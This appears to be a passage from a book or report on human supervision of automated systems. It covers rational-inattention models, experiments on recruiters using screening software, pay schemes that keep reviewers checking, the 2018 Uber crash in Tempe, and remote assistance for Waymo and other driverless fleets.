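### Dividing attention among several systems

A supervisor in charge of several systems can put more attention into some than others. The survey's example of a manager setting prices carries over. Suppose each system has a setting that should follow a moving target, and the loss is *r* times the squared gap between them. The target varies around its average with variance σ², following a bell curve. If the supervisor has to look into each system separately, the best level of attention for each is

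ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2*r*σ²))

where ξ (xi) is the weight the supervisor gives to new information, from 0 for ignoring the system to 1 for following it perfectly.

With λ = 1 and *r* = 1, a system whose target has a variance of 4 gets a weight of 0.875, and one with a variance of 1 gets 0.5. A third system with a variance of 0.4 gets no weight, although its target also varies. If the stakes in the third system were four times as high, its weight would be about 0.69. The basic theory of Senders and colleagues did not include stakes, so it would not have captured this difference.

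The formula assumes that each additional unit of attention takes the same effort. If attention instead has a fixed limit, trouble in one system also reduces the attention available for the others. Mondria and Quintana-Domeque used a fixed limit to explain how financial trouble can spread between markets, as investors move their attention from a healthy market to a distressed one. Under the formula's assumption, the two markets would be independent. Fatigue falls between the two assumptions because it makes each additional unit of attention take more effort.

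The model also differs from Sheridan's, in which the supervisor periodically takes a full look and learns nothing in between. A rationally inattentive supervisor typically takes in a little information all the time and moves their estimate partway towards it. The supervisor is therefore slow to respond to changes, and mistakes tend to carry over from one period to the next.

### A machine that rules out some of the cases

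In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use rational inattention to study how starting from a machine's assessment changes a person's decisions and effort. Each case in their model is good or bad, and the person answers yes or no. A correct answer is worth 1, and each unit of attention reduces the payoff by λ. Receiving the machine's signal requires no attention. A negative signal means the case is certainly bad, while a positive one makes it more likely that the case is good, but the person still has to judge it.

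Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine never reduces the share of correct decisions or makes the person reject more good cases, but that it can make the person approve more bad ones. Two hypothetical banks, each with 1,000 applications and λ = 1, illustrate how this happens. With these figures, reading an application is worthwhile only when its chance of being good is between 27% and 73%.

| Bank and machine | Bad loans approved | Good loans refused | What the person reads |
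|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A: 200 good applications, no machine | 0 | 200 | Nothing |
| Bank A: machine rules out 600 | 54 | 54 | The other 400 |
| Bank B: 500 good applications, no machine | 134 | 134 | All 1,000 |
| Bank B: machine rules out 375 | 125 | 0 | Nothing |

Without the machine, the person at Bank A refuses every application unread because so few are good. Once the machine has ruled out 600, half of the rest are good, which makes them worth reading. Mistakes fall from 200 to 108, but the person now approves some bad loans and has more work to do. At Bank B, the machine leads the person to stop reading. It rules out 375 applications, and 80% of the rest are good, so the person approves them all.

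More generally, the proofs show that the machine adds to the reviewer's effort only if good cases are fairly rare and close reading takes a lot of effort. A reviewer who can read closely with little effort would have read the cases anyway, so the machine saves that person work. If close reading takes too much effort, the reviewer ignores even the cases that the machine leaves. The employer who most hopes that software will relieve an overloaded reviewer may therefore find that it gives the reviewer more to read.

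In a more general version of the model, a negative signal leaves some doubt about the case. Accuracy still never falls, but the person may refuse more good cases than before. The accuracy result assumes that the person gives the machine's signal exactly the weight it deserves. Balzer and Young (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception*, explain that rational models of information cannot represent someone who is always too optimistic or too pessimistic, because the person's beliefs must average out to the original probability. The model therefore does not cover a reviewer who treats a 70% chance as near certainty, and the machine could make that reviewer's decisions worse.

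### Workers who respond to an inattentive manager

Unlike loan applications, employees may change their behaviour when a manager stops looking. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) simulated a manager who sets wages and pays for each bit of information about the workers. (A bit is 0.69 of the units used above.) The price per bit could differ between output and effort. Problems of this kind quickly become too hard to solve on paper, so the simulation used reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward.

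In a version with a single step, attention costs led the manager to choose simpler wage schemes, which earned less profit and left the workers better off. In a longer version with several workers, inattention to output narrowed the pay gap between more and less able workers. Inattention to effort led workers to work harder for almost no extra pay. Mu and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each worker leave all of them worse off. One plausible explanation is that a manager who cannot see effort mistakes hard work for ability, so every worker tries to look able and none gains an advantage.

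These results come only from simulated workers, and there are no experimental data to compare them to. They suggest that a supervisor should consider what to neglect as well as how much, since the same reduction in attention can have opposite effects on the people being supervised, depending on where it is made.

### The objection from satisficing

The model looks self-defeating to followers of Simon. It assumes that people cannot process everything, then has them solve a problem that may be harder than the original one. The supervisor in the example had to know *p*, *L*, *M* and λ, and solve an equation involving exponentials, before deciding whether to open a file. That calculation also takes attention, so the supervisor would have to decide how much attention to spend on it, and so on without end. A satisficer avoids this regress by setting a tolerable level of losses and checking more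 when losses exceed it.

Defenders agree that real people don't do these sums. Maćkowiak and colleagues call rational inattention an "as-if model", a benchmark for people who behave as though they had found the best strategy. They expect it to work best for repeated decisions, where a person can learn a strategy through experience and then apply it with little effort. For example, a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at. But a driver is unlikely to work out in time what to look at when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins, and the defenders do not claim that the model fits such cases well. The voltmeter experiment supports this defence, because its observers came close to the theory only after hours of practice.

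The defence is reasonable for a reviewer who handles many similar files and finds out which decisions were wrong. It is weaker for a new system, and weakest for a supervisor who has stopped reading and so gets no feedback to learn from. Suppose the error rate is 5% but the supervisor with λ = 1 believes it is 1%. The supervisor reads nothing, never discovers the mistake, and loses 200 per 1,000 decisions instead of 165. The survey acknowledges that mistaken beliefs can be especially harmful in this model because they also misdirect attention. The small random sample suggested in the first chapter would reveal the mistake, but the one-decision model gives the supervisor no reason to take it.

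The two approaches also predict different behaviour. A rationally inattentive supervisor checks more when the stakes rise and less when the software improves, while a satisficer has no reason to do either as long as losses stay within the tolerated level. Balzer and Young cite evidence that attention responds to incentives, which counts against a satisficer with a fixed tolerance. But this evidence does not establish rational inattention, because most models in which information is costly also predict more attention when the stakes are higher.

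### Experiments on the cost of attention

Tests of the mutual-information cost are more specific, and several have found evidence against it. In the choice rule, the situation *x* affects choices only through the payoffs, so if two kinds of error have the same payoffs, the supervisor should be equally likely to catch either, even if one is much rarer or harder to see.

In a 1977 experiment by Shaw and Shaw, participants watched a screen for a signal that appeared in some places more often than in others. They made larger errors when it appeared in an unusual place. With a mutual-information cost, the errors would not depend on how likely the location was. Maćkowiak and colleagues attribute the difference to participants having to search the whole screen, whereas the model assumes people can get information in whatever form suits them best.

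Caplin and Dean, and later Dean and Neligh, ran experiments in which participants judged the number of balls on a display. Telling 49 from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but with the same odds and rewards, the two tasks are equally difficult in the model. According to the survey, the model would apply better if participants could ask someone knowledgeable which colour had more balls.

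Some checks give the supervisor no choice about what information to gather. Sims gave the example of an oil prospector who can find out what is underground only by drilling a test well. That cost is physical, so a model with a fixed cost per observation suits it better. Phoning an applicant's employer is a similar check, so the break-even rule from the first chapter may describe it better than mutual information does. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect broad predictions, such as more attention to more important matters, to hold under any reasonable cost function. But precise figures like the 1.2% threshold depend on the formula, so a supervisor should not use them as targets.

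Reviewing a long loan file is more like searching a crowded screen than asking a knowledgeable friend, so reviewers probably miss unusual and subtle errors more often than the model predicts, even when those errors cost as much as the common, obvious ones. A bank that wants staff to catch a rare kind of fraud may have to tell them where to look for it, because they will have learned from experience to look where errors usually are.

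## Recruiters and hiring software: why better systems get less attention

The rational inattention model predicts that people read less closely as software becomes more accurate. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction on professional recruiters who used software to help screen job applications. Recruiters with the better of two imperfect systems spent less time on each application. The paper claims that they also made worse decisions, but this is much less certain.

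### An experiment with 181 recruiters

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter can accept the software's recommendation or make an effort to find the right answer for certain. Suppose the recruiter dislikes that effort as much as a 10% chance of a mistake. If a recommendation has a 12% chance of being wrong, the recruiter investigates and gets the answer right. If better software cuts that chance to 8%, the recruiter accepts the recommendation and is wrong 8% of the time, so the improvement makes the decisions worse. The change is abrupt because Dell'Acqua made the check infallible to keep the mathematics simple. In the previous chapter's example, where the supervisor could read with more or less care, better software led to only slightly more missed errors.

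To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which candidates to interview based only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths skills, so he knew which decisions were correct.

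He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One worked without software. The other three received recommendations that were right about 75% or 85% of the time, or almost always, and their instructions stated which. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each. The analysis covers the other 32 and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below combine the average for the group without software with the paper's estimates of how much each system changed that average.

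| Accuracy of the software | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 20.2 | – | 72.3% |
| 75% | 30.2 | 53% | 75.4% |
| 85% | 18.8 | 74% | 74.4% |
| Almost perfect | 18.8 | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% software spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% software, a statistically significant difference. They did not open significantly more sections of the application, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about much the same information.

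### Did worse software lead to better decisions?

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The 75% group made correct decisions one percentage point more often than the 85% group, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Dell'Acqua's claim rests mainly on a ten-point score that also reflected recruiters' confidence in each decision. The 75% group scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker software.

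Even if the one-point gap is real, the extra accuracy was expensive. Over 100 applications, the 75% group spent 19 more minutes than the 85% group, or about $13 in wages for one more correct decision.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises a more basic objection by comparing the recruiters with the software working alone. Recruiters in the 85% group would have been right about 85% of the time, instead of 74%, if they had accepted every recommendation. Recruiters with almost perfect software only matched the 85% software working alone. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

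The figures in the table suggest that unnecessary overrides hurt the 85% group's accuracy more than inattention did. For every 100 applications, these recruiters rejected about 26 recommendations. To end up with 74% correct, they must have fixed about 8 of the software's 15 mistakes and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. By the same arithmetic, the 75% group would have fixed about 24 of the software's 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe because they were wrong 28% of the time on their own, so these estimates are rough at best.

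Dell'Acqua has a reason for keeping recruiters involved. Applicants can learn to game hiring software, and some websites offer to help them. The people in the OECD survey had no motive to game the software, so it might be less accurate with real applicants.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time and effort. He notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the 85% software as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% software as performing "well" with "some mistakes". The recruiters may have been responding to the wording.

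Later research has not settled the question. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites two 2025 analyses that are consistent with Dell'Acqua's model. Lu and Tomlin showed that giving managers a prediction machine may reduce the effort they put into forecasting demand, and Guan and colleagues showed that the most accurate machine may not produce the best results once people respond to it.

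Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a different problem, found in a study of several hundred radiologists. Alex Moehring and his collaborators gave them an AI tool that outperformed about three-quarters of radiologists on its own, but on average they did no better with it than without it. They gave the tool too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence when it often rested on information they had already seen. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker tool could help if it drew on different information. That would be a reason to prefer weaker software even if radiologists' effort never varied.

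### Paying people to look for rare errors

An employer can pay reviewers to stay attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued in 2025 that doing so becomes more expensive as the software improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose each check costs the reviewer *e* in effort. As in the break-even rule, *p* is the error rate and *d* is the reviewer's chance of catching an error. If the employer pays a bonus *B* for each error caught, a check earns the reviewer *p·d·B* on average. A reviewer who cares only about pay and effort will make the check only if that is at least *e*, so the bonus must satisfy

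*B* ≥ *e*/(*p·d*)

With *e* = $1 and *d* = 0.8, the smallest sufficient bonus is $25 at an error rate of 5% and $250 at 0.5%.

This scheme costs the employer an average of $1 per check at either error rate, because the employer pays the bigger bonus less often. The paradox arises when the employer can see only whether the final decision was right, and so has to pay for correct decisions whether or not the reviewer contributed. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who accepts everything is right 99.5% of the time, and checking raises that to 99.9%. To make that gain of 0.4 percentage points worth $1 of effort, the employer has to pay $250 for every correct decision. The employer also cannot recover the money by charging people a fee to work there.

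The table compares the two schemes for a bank that saves $500 for each error caught.

| Error rate | Bonus needed | Value of a check to the bank | Cost per check, paying for caught errors | Cost per check, paying for correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $40 | $1 | $12.25 |
| 5% | $25 | $20 | $1 | $24.75 |
| 0.5% | $250 | $2 | $1 | $249.75 |

At 0.5%, a check is still worth twice the effort it takes, but a bank that pays for correct decisions would lose heavily by encouraging checks.

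Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of Bastani and Cachon's result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. When pay rises in proportion to the number of correct decisions, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate pay formulas may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. Random spot checks don't solve the problem either, because someone who has accepted everything will pass nearly all of them.

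The theorem does not cover bonuses for caught errors, which depend on what the reviewer changed as well as on whether the final decision was right. To pay these bonuses, the bank has to confirm that each correction was justified, which may be impossible for a loan it refused. Reviewers also have a reason to dispute doubtful cases unless they are penalized for mistaken overrides. Their income becomes erratic too, since at an error rate of 0.5%, someone who checks 100 files a day would earn no bonus on about two days in three.

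### Why predictable weak spots help

Bastani and Cachon expect firms to respond in one of three ways, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. A firm might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Relying on the software alone can be sensible, unless a single failure could be catastrophic. At an error rate of 0.5%, unreviewed decisions cost the bank an average of $2.50 each, far less than paying for correct decisions would. Choosing worse software is harder to defend, because it will certainly make more errors but may not make people more vigilant. Dell'Acqua's experiment offers little support for that choice, since the 85% software did better alone than the recruiters did with either imperfect system.

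Bastani and Cachon see more promise in systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the bank's software makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions. If the errors could be anywhere, reviewers have to check every decision, and paying for correct decisions would cost the bank about $2.5 million to catch 40 errors worth $20,000. Now suppose all 50 errors occur among 500 applications of a recognisable kind. The error rate in that group is 10%, so the bank can pay for checks on those applications alone and catch the same 40 errors for $6,125.

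This also changes which skills an employer should look for. Wharton reports that Cachon sees judging when to trust AI as a third skill, in addition to reviewing its output and fixing it. A radiologist who knows which diseases a tool recognises reliably can leave those to the tool and concentrate on the rest.

### Why similar workers check so differently

Some workers may stop checking the software's results while others with almost the same ability continue. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) explains how this can happen even if everyone is rational and has accurate beliefs about the software. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to the software and check the result, or give it to the software and accept the result unchecked.

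In one of their examples, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the software at 65%. The worker gains 8 from each success and loses 6 from each failure. Accepting the software's work unchecked therefore lowers the worker's average payoff by 1.4 per task, but saves the effort of doing the task by hand.

If the effort saved is worth 2, the worker gains 0.6 by delegating. A worker who is poor at spotting errors will then not check, because even a brief look isn't worth the effort. The worker is better off, but the success rate drops from 75% to 65%, which may hurt the employer much more than the worker.

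If the effort saved is worth only 1, delegating without checking leaves the worker 0.4 worse off. Delegation then makes sense only if checking can make up that loss, which depends on how good the worker is at finding errors. A worker just below the required skill does every task by hand, while one just above it delegates every task and, with the paper's figures, catches about 35% of the software's mistakes. The worker switches completely because the payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated. Deming's inspection rule is all-or-nothing for the same reason.

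Huang and colleagues show that a modest difference in skill, or in the effort a task requires, could be enough to make one employee review carefully and another approve everything. The second employee may not be lazy, so better training or a clearer display might do more than a reprimand. But improving a worker's checking skill can also backfire, because someone who used to do the work by hand may be tempted to delegate it.

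### Why people miss rare errors even when they try

Experiments on visual search suggest that a reviewer who checks a decision is less likely to catch an error when errors are rare. The analysis so far has assumed that rarity makes no difference. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

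One likely reason is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Reading a loan file is a different task, so the exact rates may not apply. But if the pattern holds, better software lowers the value of a check in two ways, because there are fewer errors to find and reviewers miss more of those that remain. Higher pay might persuade reviewers to open the file, but it would not necessarily restore the share of errors they catch.

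### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Employers can deliberately add errors so that recruiters encounter them more often. Airport security does something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and later notifies the screener that it was a test.

Yin and colleagues propose a similar remedy for the incentive problem. The employer plants errors in a small share of tasks whose correct answers it knows, and pays a bonus for each planted error the reviewer corrects. If that share is *r*, checking is worthwhile when the bonus is at least *e*/(*r·d*). If 5% of tasks contain planted errors, the required bonus is $25 however accurate the software becomes, and the average cost is $1 per task. Ordinary test questions with known answers don't have this effect, because the software usually gets them right, so a reviewer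 can pass by accepting everything.

Planted errors also measure the catch rate. The bank in the first chapter could not tell whether finding six errors in 1,000 files meant good software and careful reviewers or worse software and careless reviewers. If its reviewers also caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, so the files contained roughly ten real errors.

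The technique may also help with the perceptual problem. In laboratory experiments that Wolfe and other colleagues published in 2007, short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again. The researchers also found that rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to report a target, without making them worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Overcoming that reluctance is therefore likely to produce more false alarms as well as fewer misses.

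Those false alarms could cancel the benefit. Suppose the bank has 10,000 applications with an error rate of 1%, and adds 1,000 planted errors, so about one file in ten is wrong. At three minutes each, the additional files take 50 hours and cost $2,000. If the 2005 miss rates applied, reviewers would catch 14 more of the 100 real errors, saving $7,000. The bank would gain $5,000 a day, but 17 more mistaken overrides, at $300 each, would eliminate that gain. The bank must also withdraw any planted error a reviewer misses before it affects a customer.

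The method works only if reviewers cannot tell which errors are planted. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the software's output or reusing its past mistakes. Altering output is easy to do in bulk, but the resulting mistakes may look artificial. Past mistakes look natural, but there may not be enough of them. They also include only the kinds of error that someone has already caught, so reviewers could do well on them and still miss a new kind of failure.

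## Safety drivers and remote assistants: watching automated cars

Someone supervising an automated car may have only two seconds between the first sign of an error and a collision, so companies testing such cars have put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road continuously. Driverless taxis have nobody at the controls, and their software contacts a remote assistant when it encounters something it can't interpret. One assistant can serve dozens of cars, provided the software detects when help is needed.

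### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

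| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
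| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

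Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

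The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

Nineteen minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alert that it was about to disengage, and the same driver took control three seconds later. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time, so a similar response to an alert at that moment might just have been fast enough. But the software sounded no alert then, because it had not yet identified the pedestrian as an obstacle.

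### From two people to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other, in the passenger seat, recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to the driver. This let the company run more cars with the same staff.

The NTSB concluded that removing the second person from the car gave the driver more to do and took away a safeguard. The second person could have noticed a hazard, although someone typing on a laptop would not have been watching the road all the time. They would also have been sitting next to a driver who was watching television, and the NTSB considered that a second person's presence reminded the driver of their responsibilities.

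Uber could also have checked on its drivers through the camera pointed at them in each car. Managers told the NTSB that they looked at the videos infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 drivers breaking the phone policy, and they dismissed nine and retrained nine. Since they did not choose the videos at random, that count gives little idea of how common phone use was. Nobody had reported the driver in the Tempe crash, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of her. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

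Random checks would have taken little time. Uber had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching one five-minute clip of each driver per week would have taken 21 hours in total, or about 80 minutes per supervisor. Five minutes of video is plenty to reveal a driver who looks down a third of the time. Drivers who knew about the checks would also have had a reason to put their phones away.

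The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attentiveness in real time and limited the cars to 25 mph.

### Why people stop watching

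The classic experiments on sustained attention began as wartime research. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on submarine patrols missed signals, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their task. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show this decline in performance.

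Uber recommended a break every two and a half hours of driving but required one only after four and a half. By Mackworth's results, even two and a half hours was much too long for a task in which almost nothing happens. Attention may decline more slowly in a car, because a busy road gives a driver more to look at than a blank dial does.

Automation complacency explains the Tempe crash better than declining vigilance does, since the driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Declining vigilance fits poorly because Mackworth's participants were trying to see the jumps, whereas she was already looking down at the centre console before the car reached a public road. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue.

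Blaming a missed problem on complacency is circular if the miss is the only evidence of complacency. Neville Moray, whose work on dials appeared in an earlier chapter, made this objection with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000. A person who looks at each instrument exactly as often as they should will still miss some faults, so the test for complacency is whether they looked less often than they should have. The driver in Tempe clearly did. At 44 mph, a car travels more than 300 feet during a five-second glance at a phone.

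In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied how an automated system's record affects how well people monitor it. Participants did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They kept a moving target centred and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system corrected faults on the engine gauges. Participants had to notice and correct any faults it missed. The system caught a constant 88% or 56% of faults for some participants, and alternated between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

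Participants noticed about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. This drop in the catch rate makes the break-even error rate about two and a half times as high, if false alarms are negligible. The researchers found no clear difference between the constant 88% and constant 56% systems, so whether reliability varied seems to have mattered more than how high it was. When participants watched only the gauges, they noticed nearly all of the failures whether or not the reliability varied. This supports the NTSB's concern about giving one person both jobs. It does not contradict Mackworth, whose sessions were much longer and whose signals were harder to see.

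The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave the operator the parts they could not automate. They also ask the operator to check that the system is working properly, although they installed it because it does the job better. The operator gets little practice and may have to take over after something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

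With an alarm, the operator can do something else until it sounds. Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working, and an operator who has trusted it for months probably would not.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Remote assistance replaces continuous watching with something like Bainbridge's alarm. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). The cars gave more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

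That is one assistant for every 43 cars, or 1.4 minutes of an assistant's time for each hour that a car is in the fleet. But many of those cars are parked or charging. Assuming cars average 20 mph when driving, four million miles takes 200,000 hours, so about 1,190 cars are moving at any moment, or 17 for each assistant.

| Arrangement | Staff minutes per hour |
|---|---|
| Uber test car until autumn 2017 | 120 |
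| Uber test car at the time of the crash | 60 |
| Waymo, per moving car at an assumed 20 mph | 3.5 |
| Waymo, per car in the fleet | 1.4 |

The Waymo figures are upper limits on the help each car receives, because they include time assistants spend waiting for requests. They also include a specialist team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. The total is about 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, averaged over 400,000 rides.

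The fleet has since grown to more than 3,800 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which would be 54 per assistant if Waymo still had 70 on duty. The article treats 70 as Waymo's total number of assistants, but keeping 70 on duty day and night takes nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks.

### What assistants may do, and how fast

Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. The companies all distinguish advising a vehicle from driving it. For example, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless truck company Aurora, compares remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Aurora's software acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.

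According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a car may contact an assistant in any ambiguous situation, even if the software's confidence is high enough to proceed. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the assistant answers. This low threshold makes a car less likely to fail to request help when it needs it, but also takes up assistants' attention with questions that turn out not to matter. If assistants come to expect trivial questions, this may encourage approval fatigue (see the chapter on coding agents).

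Tesla gives its assistants more control. Tesla said in its reply that, as a last resort, they can take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car at 2 mph out of a lane on a fast road, but had never used it outside training.

Waymo says its remote assistants take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer, including the time spent looking at the situation. A one-way signal typically takes 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those in the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats these transmission delays as a serious risk. They would be if the assistant were steering, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to someone who needs several seconds to understand a scene.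 Waymo's letter does not give the slowest response times, which would be more informative than the average.

Markey's office also found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Motional replied that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. Without the total, nobody outside the companies can calculate how much time an assistant has for each request.

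### The right question and the wrong answer

A remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car, which had nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no collision.

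The car's first decision was correct, but the review changed it to a dangerous one. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore unsafe advice. That protection may work when an assistant suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It is much weaker when the assistant answers a factual question that the software could not resolve, because the software then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

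Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence. Waymo's overseas assistants need only a local licence, but this assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. One possible cause is that the assistant joined the scene with no background and saw other drivers passing the bus. Four passed it before the assistant answered. Waymo assesses its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

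Waiting for the bus would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong answer could have killed a child. It would therefore make sense for the car to stay stopped until the bus moved or a second assistant confirmed the answer.

### When many cars ask at once

Sharing 70 assistants among thousands of cars works well when the cars run into trouble independently, because usually only a few need help at the same time. In a city-wide problem, many need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some cars asked an assistant to confirm first. Waymo said that a spike in these requests had created a backlog, and that the delayed answers had added to congestion.

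Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Seventy assistants can then answer 140 requests a minute, so hardly any car has to wait when requests arrive at an ordinary rate of 50 a minute. But if 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits about seven minutes. The average ratio of cars to assistants is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether a company has enough staff for an emergency.

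A company can employ spare assistants, who will be idle most of the time, or put fewer cars on the road. According to its reply, Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, makes fewer taxis available, brings in more assistants or transfers work to another centre. Waymo could also reduce requests by having its cars proceed at dark signals without confirmation, at the risk of more errors that no person has a chance to catch.

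### When the car does not ask

A more serious problem arises when the software is wrong but doesn't request help. In San Francisco in October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A remote assistant could have told the car to stay still, but the software moved without waiting for advice.

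Most collisions happen too quickly for a request to a remote assistant, and Waymo says its requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. In Santa Monica, one of its cars braked but still hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries. In the NTSB's account, the remote assistant became involved only after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb.

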